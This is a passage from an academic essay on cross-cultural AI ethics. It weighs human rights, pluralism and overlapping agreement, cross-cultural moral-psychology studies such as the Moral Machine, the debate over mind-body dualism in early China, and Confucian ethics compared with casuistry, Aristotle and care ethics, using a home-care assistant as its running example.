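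The strongest defence relies on none of the four claims. An argument can be sound even if others in its tradition reject it. Mencius's reasons for pulling his sister-in-law out of the water are no weaker because Han Fei would have preferred a published law, and Metz's case against deceiving people doesn't depend on how many Zulu speakers agree with it. A designer can test either argument against hard cases and use it if it holds up, without believing that the tradition is uniform, unchanging, closed, or the cause of what its members think. Hountondji should welcome this approach, since he wanted authors to defend their own views instead of attributing them to their ancestors.

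The drawback is that the name of the tradition no longer supports the conclusion. Attributing an argument to Mencius gives credit and helps readers find the source, but calling it "the Chinese view" adds no further reason to accept it. A sound argument also can't show that a particular group of people accepts its conclusion. If a clinic in Durban installs an "Ubuntu assistant" because its patients are assumed to share those values, it still has to ask them whether they do.

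## Human rights, shared principles and pluralism as alternatives

A clinic in Durban can ask its patients what they value, but a manufacturer that sells the same home-care assistant in Durban, Shanghai and Copenhagen also has to decide what the assistant must never do to anyone. Universalists would apply the same standards to everyone, usually human rights. Pluralists also want some shared standards but would let people interpret them differently. Neither group builds its ethics on a single tradition, and some in each avoid essentialising, but others make sweeping claims about countries instead of about Confucians.

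### The case for common standards

Universalists can point to how similar existing AI ethics codes are. In 2019 Anna Jobin and colleagues compared 84 sets of AI guidelines and sorted their contents into 11 principles. *Escaping the Western Cosm-Ethical Hegemony* (Goffi, 2021) reports that no principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half. The overlap extends to China, where the Beijing AI Principles of 2019 call on developers to respect "human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights" (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020, *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*).

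The guidelines use the same words for these principles but differ on what they mean. For example, two banks can both promise fairness even if one means equal error rates for every group and the other means the same rules for every applicant.

Human rights are more precise. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, sets out everyone's rights in thirty articles. The London institute Chatham House argues that people working on AI governance have wrongly overlooked human rights, which are internationally accepted and come with ways of holding violators to account.

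A person can also claim her rights against her own authorities. Suppose the elders of a village agree, after a long and friendly discussion, to let the police scan every face in the market. A woman hiding from her husband can object that they have given away something that was hers. Cao makes the related argument that an exception for culture would harm women's rights in particular, because many practices that deny women freedom and equality are defended as tradition. Human rights avoid essentialising here because the woman can claim them without anyone first deciding what her culture is.

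The philosopher Cansu Canca thinks the Declaration helps people find problems but not solve them. Her example, in Canca (2019), *AI & Global Governance*, is software that diagnoses disease. It serves the right to life, but its developers need patients' records, which threatens the right to privacy. If engineers can protect the records fully, the conflict disappears, and utilitarians and Kantians would have recommended the same solution. If they can't, they can't use the Declaration to decide how much privacy to give up for better diagnosis. The old man's rights conflict in the same way when he hides that he has stopped taking a drug for seizures.

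Canca goes too far when she calls this a dead end. Judges in human-rights cases regularly ask whether an intrusion was necessary and proportionate to its purpose. Canca could reply that judging proportion is the ethical reasoning she recommends, and that judges in different countries will do it differently. A designer who adopts human rights still has to weigh them, but starts with a list of things that can't simply be left out.

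### Two ways of using culture as an excuse

Supporters of human rights also need an answer to people who say that their culture exempts them. Pak-Hang Wong (2020), in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?*, distinguishes two versions of this excuse. Some people deny that the local culture holds a value. For example, a company selling cameras for care-home bedrooms might say that old people here have never cared about privacy. Others claim that the culture holds a conflicting value, as when an official says that people here think it is good for the state to intervene in their lives.

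Different evidence counts against each excuse. Residents who hang towels over the cameras refute the company's excuse but not the official's, because people may really want a strong state. But someone can want the state to keep order and still expect the police to get a warrant, so the official has to show how people rank the two values. According to the Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996), disagreements between cultures about the less settled rights are often about such priorities. Governments accused of slavery or genocide usually deny the accusation and seldom cite culture as a defence. Both excuses treat a culture as uniform, and the person offering one often stands to gain from it.

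Human-rights theorists have long discussed cultural pluralism, but Wong says that supporters of human rights in AI have neglected this challenge. He thinks their approach may not transfer easily to "non-Western" settings and is incomplete until they explain what part culture should play, or why it should play none. He wants them to take account of cultural values for practical as well as philosophical reasons. One practical reason might be that people are more willing to follow a standard they can defend in their own terms.

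Mark Coeckelbergh, who proposed the Ubuntu robot, takes the criticism further in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics* (2025), saying that cultures with more emphasis on community may not consider individual rights important at all. The claim is so broad that it comes close to Wong's first excuse. Kwame Gyekye valued community highly and still thought that people hold rights against it, so a critic needs to say which people reject individual rights and what the evidence is.

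A narrower criticism, that agreeing on a right does not settle what violates it, is more convincing. Everyone may have a right to privacy, but people disagree reasonably about whether a daughter who manages her father's care is intruding on his. Supporters of human rights can also make room for culture within their own framework. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025), for example, treats cultural rights as part of human rights.

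### Sen and "Asian values"

Governments were using culture in this way long before anyone applied the argument to AI. In the 1990s several Southeast Asian governments objected that the existing human-rights documents mostly represented Western values. Davidson (2001), in *East versus West*, calls their arguments something of a caricature. Lee Kuan Yew, who had led Singapore, and Mahathir Mohamad, Malaysia's prime minister, became the best-known defenders of "Asian values", which usually meant discipline, loyalty to family and respect for authority. But Asian leaders disagreed with each other, as HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Teaching Human Rights* points out. Kim Dae-jung, later president of South Korea, answered Lee in *Foreign Affairs*, where Lee had given his views.

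The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen replied in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997). About 60% of the world's people lived in Asia, and Sen doubted that any values could both unite them and set them apart from everyone else. He cited Confucius, who told a student to serve a prince by telling him the truth even if it offends. He also cited the Indian emperor Ashoka, who promoted religious tolerance in the third century BCE, and the Mughal emperor Akbar, who did so in the sixteenth century, while inquisitors in Europe were still trying heretics. Sen found authoritarians in Asia too, such as the Indian political writer Kautilya, but pointed out that Aristotle had left women and slaves out of his defence of freedom.

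An emperor who tolerates heretics can change his mind, so his tolerance is not a right that they can claim. Sen argued that Aristotle, like Ashoka, lacked the modern idea of human rights, so nobody can trace it back through an unbroken Western tradition and deny Asians a similar ancestry. His argument counts against treating either Asia or the West as uniform, but it doesn't show what most people in Singapore think today, which would have to be found out through surveys.

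The governments also argued from sovereignty, claiming that human rights are each nation's own affair. *Asian Values and the Universality of Human Rights* (Li, 2004) separates this claim, which the Chinese government made in a 1991 White Paper, from the cultural argument. A government can make the claim whatever its people believe, so no reading of Confucius can refute it. *A Culture of Human Rights in East Asia* (Le, 2012) describes the same government using the cultural argument to justify suppressing free speech during the Arab Spring. One way to tell the two arguments apart is to ask an official who defends face recognition as part of his culture whether he would remove the cameras if most people objected. If he wouldn't, he is defending sovereignty, and has to explain why ruling people entitles a government to watch them.

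### Goffi on who writes the codes

Emmanuel Goffi, of the Global AI Ethics Institute in Paris, makes the opposite accusation, that the supposedly universal codes are Western. Western countries produced 57 of Jobin's 84 documents, and the United States and Britain wrote more than half of the 57. Goffi estimates that the West has just over 15% of the world's people. China, India and Africa have 52%, but he found hardly any codes from them.

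He calls much of this writing "cosm-ethics", meaning ethical vocabulary used like make-up to cover strategic interests. His main example is the European Union. In 2019 its experts presented trustworthiness as a moral requirement for AI, while its strategy papers described public trust as a way to make European industry competitive.

Goffi's figures are from 2021 or earlier, so they leave out later documents such as the African Union's 2024 strategy. They also show who published the codes rather than whose values the codes express. An American company's code may reflect its lawyers' concerns more than American values. But the complaint about fairness doesn't depend on the codes' content, because a woman in Accra can agree with all of a global code and still object that nobody consulted her.

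Goffi's further claim, that no universal values exist, is less convincing. He argues that if people everywhere shared some values, they wouldn't struggle to agree on global rules. But nearly everyone thinks killing is wrong, and people still argue about war and self-driving cars. His own position also depends on at least one universal value, respect for diversity. He cites article 4 of UNESCO's 2001 Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity to support it, but that article also forbids anyone to invoke cultural diversity to infringe human rights.

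He proposes instead that each area set its own limits on AI, with a neutral body to mediate between areas that disagree. He borrows the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's definition of culture as "the collective programming of the mind", which implies that a culture is uniform and is the cause of what its members think. He then gives most traditions a sentence or two. For example, he summarises Ubuntu as a reminder that humans are "mere cogs in a huge ecosystem". Metz would hardly accept this description, since he bases his theory on human dignity.

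Goffi therefore essentialises regions to stop the West from dominating them. He wants ordinary communities rather than diplomats to decide, but doesn't explain how those communities could overrule their own governments.

### Ess's shared focal values

Charles Ess, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, looks for a position between monism, the belief that one's own norms bind everyone, and relativism, the belief that no norms do. In *2021 Summer Issue Special* (Ess, 2021), he objects that consistent relativists would have to tolerate genocide and racism as well as unfamiliar customs. He is also dissatisfied with the search for common ground, because people can easily come to despise anyone who doesn't share it.

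Ess instead developed *pros hen* pluralism, which he defends in *Interpretative Pros Hen Pluralism* (2020). *Pros hen* is Greek for "towards one". Aristotle noticed that we call things "healthy" in different but connected senses. An apple is healthy because it helps to produce health, and an appetite is healthy because it is a sign of health. The two meanings of "bat", the animal and the stick, have no such connection. Ess thinks different cultural practices can be related like the two senses of "healthy", as different interpretations or applications of one focal value. No rule can establish whether they are, so people need *phronēsis*, or practical wisdom, a kind of judgement that improves with practice and lets them correct their own mistakes.

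Ess's main example is privacy. He writes that people in Germany and the United States protect privacy mainly as an individual right, while people in China and Thailand mainly protect the privacy of a family or group. Buddhists who regard the self as an illusion have a reason to distrust individual privacy altogether. Ess argues that one can still interpret these practices as pointing towards privacy.

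The idea can be applied to the old man's log. On the individual interpretation, privacy belongs to the old man, so the assistant needs his consent before it tells his daughter anything. On the family interpretation, privacy belongs to the household, so the assistant may tell her things it may not tell an insurance company. Both interpretations keep the log from the insurer. The manufacturer could therefore ban selling the log in every country and let each household decide which of its members may read which parts.

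But the two interpretations conflict over the daughter, who is the one asking, and calling both of them privacy doesn't settle what the assistant should say to her. They may not even share a value. If family privacy lets a bullying daughter read everything her father says and keeps out the neighbour who could help him, it protects the family's reputation but leaves him with no privacy. The two uses of "privacy" then start to look unrelated, like the meanings of "bat", rather than connected, like the meanings of "healthy".

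Almost any two practices share an aim if one describes the aim abstractly enough. Rockwell Clancy, whose article Ess introduces, interprets China's social credit system as an answer to the problem of getting large numbers of strangers to cooperate, which Western societies also face. He is right to add that he isn't defending the system, because a good aim doesn't justify every means to it.

Wong objects that Ess's pluralism leaves too much room for different ideas of the good, could help people justify evils, and can't resolve conflicts. Ess concedes most of this. He trusts practical wisdom to correct its errors over time and describes pluralism as one tool among several. He also accepts that people must sometimes take a stand. His own starts from human freedom, including the right to disobey, which puts him close to supporters of human rights on the hardest cases.

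His language sometimes suggests that cultures are fixed. He wants to preserve the "irreducible differences" that define them, and his account of privacy gives each country one interpretation. But he also warns against essentialism and says he uses "culture" only as shorthand, and some of his own examples do not follow national lines. Young Kuwaitis, for instance, used chatrooms to talk to the opposite sex without a chaperone, and sometimes to arrange love marriages, keeping these conversations private from their families.

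Other pluralists have revised the theory in this direction. Soraj Hongladarom observes that Thai attitudes to privacy are changing, especially among younger people who want a more equal society. He would look for the focal value in the actual conditions of a particular time and place. Clancy reports that people in China, Hong Kong and Singapore are in important ways more like people in Zimbabwe, Israel and Malaysia, respectively, than like one another. After these revisions, a pluralist no longer has to assume that each country has its own interpretation of privacy, and can accept that even a father and daughter in the same house may interpret it differently.

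### Agreement without shared reasons

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues write about how Europe and North America can cooperate with East Asia. They argue that people often underestimate how much mistrust comes from misunderstanding rather than fundamental disagreement. Western commentators, for instance, often describe China's social credit system as a single score for all 1.4 billion citizens. The scholars they cite describe separate schemes with different rules, in which financial institutions give most of the scores. Chinese observers, in turn, tend to treat the United States as the whole of the West, and so miss how much European privacy law differs from American law.

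ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues support their account of privacy in China with the government's November 2019 ban on 100 apps that misused personal data. The ban shows that the government restrains companies, but it doesn't show that the government limits its own surveillance, and they also mention its tracking of Uighur Muslims. Someone who fears state surveillance in China may therefore have understood the situation correctly. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that deep disagreements remain about the individual and the state, but they don't measure how much mistrust comes from those disagreements and how much from misunderstanding.

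The second argument from ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues is that people who differ on abstract questions can still agree about particular cases, and that such agreements may do more to make AI beneficial than a global consensus on fundamental values. This argument doesn't depend on how much people misunderstand each other. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of agreement an "incompletely theorized agreement". The philosopher Charles Taylor gives human rights as an example. Buddhists and many Western philosophers support the same rights, though they disagree about how special human beings are in the universe.

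The manufacturer can use this method to prohibit the home-care assistant from hiding the tablet in the old man's yoghurt, without deciding which ethical view is right. A Kantian would forbid this because it bypasses the man's reason, and Metz would forbid it as a deception. A utilitarian would worry that the man might find out and stop eating.

In 2009 Wong objected that norms with different justifications might become too thin to require anything. Such agreements might also be fragile. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a norm is more robust when several philosophies support it. They are partly right, since the norm doesn't depend on any one philosophy being true. But each party still has only its own reason to accept the norm, and may abandon it when that reason no longer applies. For example, the utilitarian might allow the yoghurt if the man could never discover it. ÓhÉigeartaigh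 and colleagues cite the treaty banning nuclear weapons as proof that practical agreement is possible, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined it. The agreement to protect the ozone layer, which they also mention, is a better example.

They reject the idea that East and West are two uniform and permanent traditions, noting that philosophers in China, Japan and Korea differ in important ways and that Western philosophy has changed a great deal. But they define cross-cultural cooperation as work between groups from different "cultures and nations", and much of their evidence concerns governments, so nations often stand in for cultures. An engineer in Shanghai may disagree with her own ministry about privacy more than she disagrees with an engineer in Lyon. The exchanges they propose between researchers would help to reveal such differences, because academics can work together while criticising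 each other's governments.

### Coeckelbergh's relational vision

Coeckelbergh thinks a global AI ethics has to deal with cultural differences, rivalry between states, and the neglect of everything that isn't human. On cultural differences he mostly sides with the pluralists. The theologian Hans Küng proposed a minimal global ethics based on dignity, human rights, solidarity and peace, but Coeckelbergh points out that people have appealed to dignity both for and against care robots. He prefers that participants find common ground through a continuing dialogue. This dialogue could include human rights among other values. He takes from the philosopher of religion Raimon Panikkar the idea that no culture is complete on its own, and from the American pragmatist John Dewey the idea that ethics is experimental and never finished.

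He admits that nationalism and war make this dialogue unlikely. He suggests a more realistic route, a minimal contract in the spirit of Thomas Hobbes, in which states accept some rules for AI because all of them would be worse off without any. Such a contract doesn't depend on a theory of culture, so it can't essentialise any culture. But if governments negotiate it for their own safety, they have little reason to protect citizens from the state.

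The most distinctive part of Coeckelbergh's proposal extends moral concern beyond human beings. AI uses energy, produces electronic waste and affects animals. He argues that AI ethics has relied on a Western liberal individualism that restricts moral status to individual humans. He contrasts this with several Indigenous worldviews, including the Māori view that all life is interconnected, which underlies the legal personhood of New Zealand's Whanganui River. Under this proposal, the manufacturer of the home-care assistant would have to consider how its data centres affect nearby rivers, even if no person complained.

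In 2022 Coeckelbergh warned against treating Ubuntu as a fixed essence, but he is less careful here. He contrasts individual privacy in Europe with collective harmony in East Asia and describes whole Indigenous peoples in a sentence or two each, though he adds that some Western philosophers think relationally and mentions Nussbaum's work on animals. His example of the Whanganui River would be more useful if he included more of its history. The river's legal status came from a settlement that the Whanganui tribes negotiated with the government after more than a century of dispute, so one can find out who asked for what and who may now speak for the river.

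His conclusion is also hard to reconcile with his method. He wants common ground to emerge from open dialogue, but he says that a global AI ethics must rest on recognising that people depend on one another and on the rest of nature. Someone who came to the dialogue believing that only individuals matter would find the main question already settled. Coeckelbergh could avoid this by presenting this relational view as his own contribution, which the other participants may reject.

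## Do the traditions reason as differently as is claimed?

Most writers who recommend Chinese, African or Buddhist thought to AI designers assume that people in these traditions reason about right and wrong differently from people in the West. This claim can be about the people who wrote the classic texts or about people alive today, and each version needs its own evidence. The claim also depends on what Western philosophers have written. If Aristotle already offers contextual reasoning, for example, a designer who wants it has less need to look outside the West.

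### Heart, mind and body in early Chinese texts

D'Ambrosio says that early Chinese writers did not separate a reasoning self from its feelings, since *xin*, the heart-mind, is the seat of both. Some scholars go further and say these writers saw no real divide between mind and body either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind (Heart-Mind) in Chinese Philosophy* cites Roger Ames, who treats the two as parts of one process he calls "bodyheartminding". It also cites François Jullien, who contrasts Greeks who separated the body from what animates it with Chinese thinkers who derived both from *qi*, a breath-like energy. The view is old. *El problema mente-cuerpo en la antigua China* (Mina, 2019) recounts that Herbert Fingarette thought Confucius had no notion of an inner mental life at all, and that Chad Hansen held that the distinction between reason and emotion does not apply to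 ancient Chinese thought.

A scholar can usually find a few passages to support a claim about how a tradition thinks, and an opponent can find others. *The Prevalence of Mind–Body Dualism in Early China* (2011) reports a more systematic test. Slingerland and Chudek randomly sampled some 600 passages containing *xin* (heart or heart-mind) from the surviving texts written before 221 BCE, when the Qin dynasty unified China. Readers recorded, for example, whether each passage contrasted the *xin* with the body and whether the *xin* was feeling or thinking. The *xin* was the only organ that writers regularly contrasted with the physical body. During the Warring States period, roughly the fifth to the third century BCE, writers also linked it less and less with emotion and increasingly treated it as the only place where higher thinking happens. Slingerland and Chudek suggest that as many more people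 learned to write, the word's meaning shifted towards a distinction that comes naturally to people everywhere.

Slingerland, Nichols and colleagues (2017), in *The Distant Reading of Religious Texts*, returned to the question with methods that need no human coders. A computer can list the words that appear near *xin* more often than chance would predict, or find groups of words that tend to appear in the same passages. Slingerland's *Mind and Body in Early China* (2018) combines these results with archaeology and psychology to attack what he calls the "myth of holism". He regards the myth as a flattering version of the Orientalism that Said described, because it still makes China the West's opposite.

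His own position is fairly modest. Hilary Smith's review of *Mind and Body in Early China* explains that he attributes to the early Chinese a "weak" dualism, in which mind and body differ in kind and may pull against each other, but also interact. He does not attribute to them the dualism of René Descartes, who held that the mind is a separate substance outside the laws that govern bodies. In one of his examples, from the *Zhuangzi*, piglets nursing at their mother realise that she has died and run away, because they had loved whatever moved her body rather than the body itself.

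He also cites psychological studies of people today. According to Sellmann's *Beyond Dualism* (2019), one of these studies found that Brazilians with little schooling separated mind from body more sharply than educated people in Britain did. If dualism were peculiar to the West, one would expect the opposite.

### What the critics of Slingerland's counts object to

Klein and Klein, in *Did the Chinese Have a Change of Heart?* (2012), raise three objections to the 2011 study. One is that differences of genre largely produce the change over time. The oldest surviving texts include a book of songs, and songs mention aching hearts more often than treatises on government do. Emotional uses of *xin* could therefore have become rarer in the record because people had started to write a different kind of book. Another objection is that the dates of the texts are extremely controversial. If the *Analects*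 grew in layers over two centuries, a passage from it may belong at either end of the trend.

Klein and Klein's remaining objection is that the measure of dualism may mislead. For example, Mencius says in one passage that the will commands the *qi* that fills the body, which a coder could reasonably mark as a contrast between mind and body. But this need not imply that the will and the *qi* are made of different stuff, since a general also commands his soldiers, and may be at odds with them, though he is made of the same stuff as they are. Lisa Raphals also points out in *Body and Mind in Early China and Greece* that Slingerland's survey leaves out texts from traditions of technical expertise.

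Sellmann thinks weak dualism is a form of nondualism, since on Slingerland's own account the mind and body always interact and the spirits of the dead have thin, invisible bodies. Slingerland also reports that experts answered "yes" in 87% of 149 entries in a database of religions when asked whether a people distinguished spirit from body. Sellmann points out that such answers can depend heavily on the wording of the question, and wonders what the experts would have said if asked whether the soul has a subtle bodily form.

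Mina concludes that the arguments for dualism are too weak to overturn the consensus that no Chinese philosopher of the period believed in two substances. Slingerland can accept that consensus, because he doesn't think they believed in two substances either. He is arguing against people like Fingarette who deny that the early Chinese had any notion of an inner life, and they seem to be wrong. The remaining dispute is smaller than the rhetoric suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Slingerland himself calls one version of his view "weak holism", and Raphals sees no clear boundary between that and weak dualism.

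Slingerland may also have overgeneralised about his opponents. In a review excerpted on the blog Warp, Weft, and Way, Jim Behuniak complains that Slingerland hastily identifies particular scholars with bad tendencies in the whole field. In a comment there, Slingerland called the review "rather intemperate".

### What this means for reason and emotion

If the trend that Slingerland and Chudek found is real, D'Ambrosio's description fits the earliest texts better than later ones such as the *Mencius* and the *Zhuangzi*, on which he and others rely. If the trend comes only from genre, his description may hold throughout. The Stanford Encyclopedia supports it for the classical period, describing the heart-mind as the seat of emotions and desires as well as thought. Slingerland's own evidence is mixed. Sellmann notes that one chapter of his book makes the *xin* the seat of thought and of moral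 emotions, while the computer analysis in the next leaves the emotions out.

Using a single word for both reason and feeling would prove little about whether a writer distinguished them. English speakers use "heart" in both "learn by heart" and "lose heart", yet they can tell remembering from despairing. To show that a writer did not distinguish reason from feeling, a scholar has to look at what the writer does when the two conflict.

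More importantly, none of these counts concern contextual reasoning. A person could believe that the mind is an immortal substance and still judge every case by its particulars, as many Catholic priests have done. Even if Slingerland were right about everything, that would not affect Mencius's reasons for rescuing his sister-in-law from the river. It would weaken the inference from a special Chinese view of the person to a special Chinese way of judging.

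It may also be a mistake to divide the traditions into Chinese and Western. The publisher's description of *Mind and Psychology in Early China* says that the early Chinese and the Greeks both thought of mind and body as continuous, unlike Europeans after Descartes. Sellmann reports that Slingerland treats individualism similarly. In Slingerland's view, Aristotle and most early Chinese thinkers stressed that human beings are social, and the northern European Enlightenment is the exception. A designer who finds modern moral theory too individualistic may therefore be objecting to a few centuries of Western thought rather than to all of it.

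### Forty million choices about a driverless car

The best-known evidence about living people comes from *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues. They built a website on which visitors decided whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. The possible victims differed in number, species, age, sex, fitness and social status, and in whether they were passengers or pedestrians and were crossing legally. These features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. They collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

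The strongest preferences worldwide were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Respondents spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones. The researchers grouped 130 countries by similarity of answers and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster.

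The Eastern cluster contains Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia as well as Japan and Taiwan, so Confucian respect for elders can't explain the whole pattern. The visitors were also volunteers with internet access, many of them young, male and educated, and they don't represent their countries. The design also forced them to favour one party over the other. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) let people say that the car should treat both parties equally, most chose that option when the parties differed in features such as sex or social status.

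A larger problem is that the experiment is badly suited to testing the claims about reasoning. A visitor sees an old woman and a boy, but not whose mother she is or what anyone has promised her. The scenarios include no roles and only about nine particulars, so people who reason from either have little or nothing to work with. The results show which verdicts people give about strangers when they know almost nothing about them.

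Awad and colleagues came closer to the question of reasoning in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (2020). They used three versions of the trolley problem, all of which sacrifice one person to save five. In the first, someone diverts the trolley onto a side track where one man is standing. In the second, the side track loops back towards the five, so the trolley stops only because it hits the man. In the third, someone pushes a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. On average across countries, about 81% of people accepted the first sacrifice, 72% the second and 51% the third.

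Participants in all 42 countries ranked the three cases in the same order, so people in each country care about how a death comes about as well as how many die. This is some evidence that sensitivity to particulars is not unique to any one tradition, though a fixed principle against using a person as a tool would produce much the same ranking.

Levels of acceptance varied considerably, and people in several Eastern countries were less willing to sacrifice anyone. The researchers connect this with low relational mobility, meaning that people can't easily replace their friends and associates. People in that position may have good reason to avoid seeming willing to push a man off a bridge. This explanation appeals to social circumstances rather than doctrine. However, it rests on a correlation between countries, and those with low relational mobility differ from others in many other ways.

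Bence Bago and colleagues (2022) tested related effects on more than 27,000 people in 45 countries. People in the Western, Eastern and Southern groups were all less willing to accept a sacrifice when the killer used his own physical force. The researchers found no strong link between a person's answers and how individualist or collectivist that person was. These results count against the expectation that "collectivist" Asians and "individualist" Westerners judge such cases by different methods.

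### A difference between averages

Even a real difference between countries may be a poor guide to the people in them. In *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?* (2011), Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz found that differences between countries accounted for, on average, only 2% to 12% of the variation in people's values, depending on the survey. The rest was variation within countries. People nearly everywhere considered values such as independence and close relationships very important.

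An invented example shows what such a figure means. Suppose that researchers ask adults in Shanghai and Copenhagen how strongly a home-care assistant should favour telling a daughter that her father has stopped his tablets. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average is 56 in Shanghai and 50 in Copenhagen. In both cities the answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If the two groups are the same size, the overall average is 53 and each city lies 3 points from it. The share of all the variation that lies between the cities is then

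3² / (3² + 10²) = 9/109, or about 8%.

With a thousand people in each city, nobody could dismiss the gap as chance, and a newspaper could truthfully report that people in Shanghai are keener on telling. But guessing from a person's city alone whether they scored above 53 would be right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If we repeatedly picked one person from each city at random, the Dane would be keener in about a third of the pairs.

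This is why anthropologists distrust sentences that begin "the Chinese believe". Hagerty and Rubinov cite the physician and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman, who calls this the "trait list approach" to culture. Someone who reads such a list learns much less about any particular person from Shanghai than the list suggests.

But a small difference can still matter to someone who has to choose for everybody at once. In the example, 62% of people in Shanghai and 38% in Copenhagen score above 53. If the people above that score want the assistant to tell and the rest don't, a manufacturer that had to ship one setting per city would be right to ship different ones. That would still disappoint 38% of customers in each city, which is a good reason to let them change the setting.

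Values may also be the wrong thing to measure. Gerard Saucier and colleagues (2015) put questions from nearly 50 psychological measures to 8,883 people, mostly students, in 33 countries. Countries differed most on religion, family roles and living arrangements, everyday norms and attachment to one's own nation, and less on the values that psychologists usually compare. Fischer and Schwartz did find an exception among values. Conformity, which in Schwartz's scheme includes honouring one's parents, came closest to being shared within a country. Views on what a daughter owes her father may therefore vary more between countries than values do on average, and a designer should not assume from the low overall figure that people in Shanghai and Copenhagen agree about it.

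### Why a survey cannot correct a text

Mencius and a survey are evidence about different things, though people who argue about whether "the Chinese" reason from context often treat each as confirming the other. Kant argued that one must not lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. If a poll found that 95% of Germans would lie, it would not change what Kant wrote or whether his argument is any good. Likewise, a survey in which most people in China preferred strict rules would not show that Mencius did.

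Texts are equally poor evidence about populations. A small number of men wrote the Chinese classics, often to persuade rulers and rivals who disagreed with them. When Mencius tells people to put their parents first, he may be repeating a common view or complaining that too few people held it. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that schoolchildren memorised the canonical texts for hundreds of years, which is one way a book could shape a population. But children can memorise a text without agreeing with it or applying it. To show an influence, researchers would have to compare people who studied the texts with otherwise similar people who did not, or trace what schools and families taught.

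Texts can also suggest survey questions. Mencius thought it mattered whether a child was one's brother's son or a neighbour's. Researchers could test whether answers to the footbridge problem change by different amounts in different countries when the man on the bridge is the respondent's father instead of a stranger. They would learn far more about relational reasoning from the size of that change than from verdicts about strangers.

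### Casuistry, particularism and practical wisdom

Each of the three kinds of reasoning also has a long history in Western philosophy. Catholic priests who heard confessions needed to know, for instance, whether a starving man who takes bread is a thief. They developed casuistry, a method of starting from cases with an obvious answer and moving step by step to harder ones. Mencius reasons in a very similar way when he compares the drowning woman with the drowning empire. Casuistry fell into disrepute after Blaise Pascal mocked the Jesuits in the 1650s for using it to excuse almost anything. His objection applies to Mencius too, since a clever enough reasoner can find a similarity between most pairs of cases.

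Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended the method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Both had worked for an American commission on research with human subjects, whose members often agreed about particular experiments but gave different reasons. A Confucian who distrusts general theories could cite the commission as a strong example.

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy makes moral reasoning depend more on context than Mencius does. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) he argues that a feature which counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. The pleasure people get from a joke is usually a reason to tell it, but if they would enjoy it because it humiliates someone in the room, their pleasure makes things worse. Dancy concludes that moral thought doesn't need principles, whereas Mencius keeps the rules of ritual as the normal guide and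 wants a good reason for each exception.

Aristotle appealed to both context and exemplars. He compared good judgement in hard cases to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to fit the shape of a stone. He also defined virtue partly by reference to a person, as the middle course that someone with practical wisdom would choose. Slingerland (2001), in *Virtue Ethics, the Analects, and the Problem of Commensurability*, sees a close parallel in *Analects* 4.10, where the *junzi* has no fixed bias for or against anything and sides with what is right. On Slingerland's reading, what is right in that passage is ultimately what the good person would do.

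Slingerland also clarifies that there is a real contrast between Kant and the Confucians about feeling. Kant knew that people need judgement to apply a principle, so it is unfair to portray him as applying rules mechanically. But he thought an action had moral worth only if the person did it from duty. Mencius praised Shun for kindness that came from his character, and would have been less impressed by an action that Shun had to force himself to do. Aristotle mostly agrees with the Confucians here, since he also thought a good person takes pleasure in acting well.

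Confucian and Aristotelian ethics are alike in structure but differ a good deal in content. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre doubted that the two could be compared. Slingerland replies that they share an account of how people become good, through long practice that trains both feeling and judgement, though their pictures of the good life differ. In *Analects* 10.23, for example, Confucius does not bow when a friend gives him a present, even a horse and cart, but he does bow for sacrificial meat. Aristotle would have understood that a wise man adjusts his conduct to the occasion, but he could not have worked out from his own ethics that the meat deserved the bow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, nothing in his account of character compares with the Confucian emphasis on ritual.

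### Care ethics, and whether Confucians belong to it

Relational reasoning has its clearest Western form in care ethics. In *In a Different Voice* (1982), the American psychologist Carol Gilligan criticised a scale of moral development that placed people who reason from universal principles at the top. She described two eleven-year-olds who were asked whether a man should steal a drug that his dying wife needs and he can't afford. Jake ranked life above property and said yes. Amy worried about what would happen to the wife if her husband went to prison, and thought that the couple and the chemist should talk until they found another way. Amy scored lower on the scale, but Gilligan thought Amy was answering a different question, about how to keep everyone's relationships intact.

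Nel Noddings turned this outlook into a moral theory in *Caring* (1984). She started from a mother's experience with her child and held that a person who cares attends to what the particular person in front of them needs, without consulting a principle. Obligation therefore depends on actual or possible relationships. Critics objected that this leaves too little obligation to distant strangers, and the Mohists made almost exactly the same objection to the Confucians.

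In 1994 the philosopher Chenyang Li argued that Confucian ethics and care ethics are deeply similar. Both make caring for others the highest ideal, rely little on general rules, and hold that it is right to care more for those who are close. An obvious difficulty is that care ethics grew out of feminism, while Confucian families subordinated wives and daughters for many centuries. Li answered that subordinating women was not essential to the Confucian idea of *ren*, so a Confucian could reject the practice.

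Daniel Star replied in *Do Confucians Really Care?* (2002) that Confucians have an ethics of virtue and roles rather than an ethics of care. A carer in Noddings's sense responds to the needs of the person in front of her, whereas a Confucian sees that person as a father, a ruler or a friend, and the role already determines much of what she should do. The difference appears when the role and the need call for different things. Suppose the old man with the tablets wants his daughter to stop behaving like a dutiful daughter and just watch football with him. Noddings would probably tell her to watch it with him. A Confucian might agree, but would first ask whether she could do so without neglecting her duty to speak to him about the drug.

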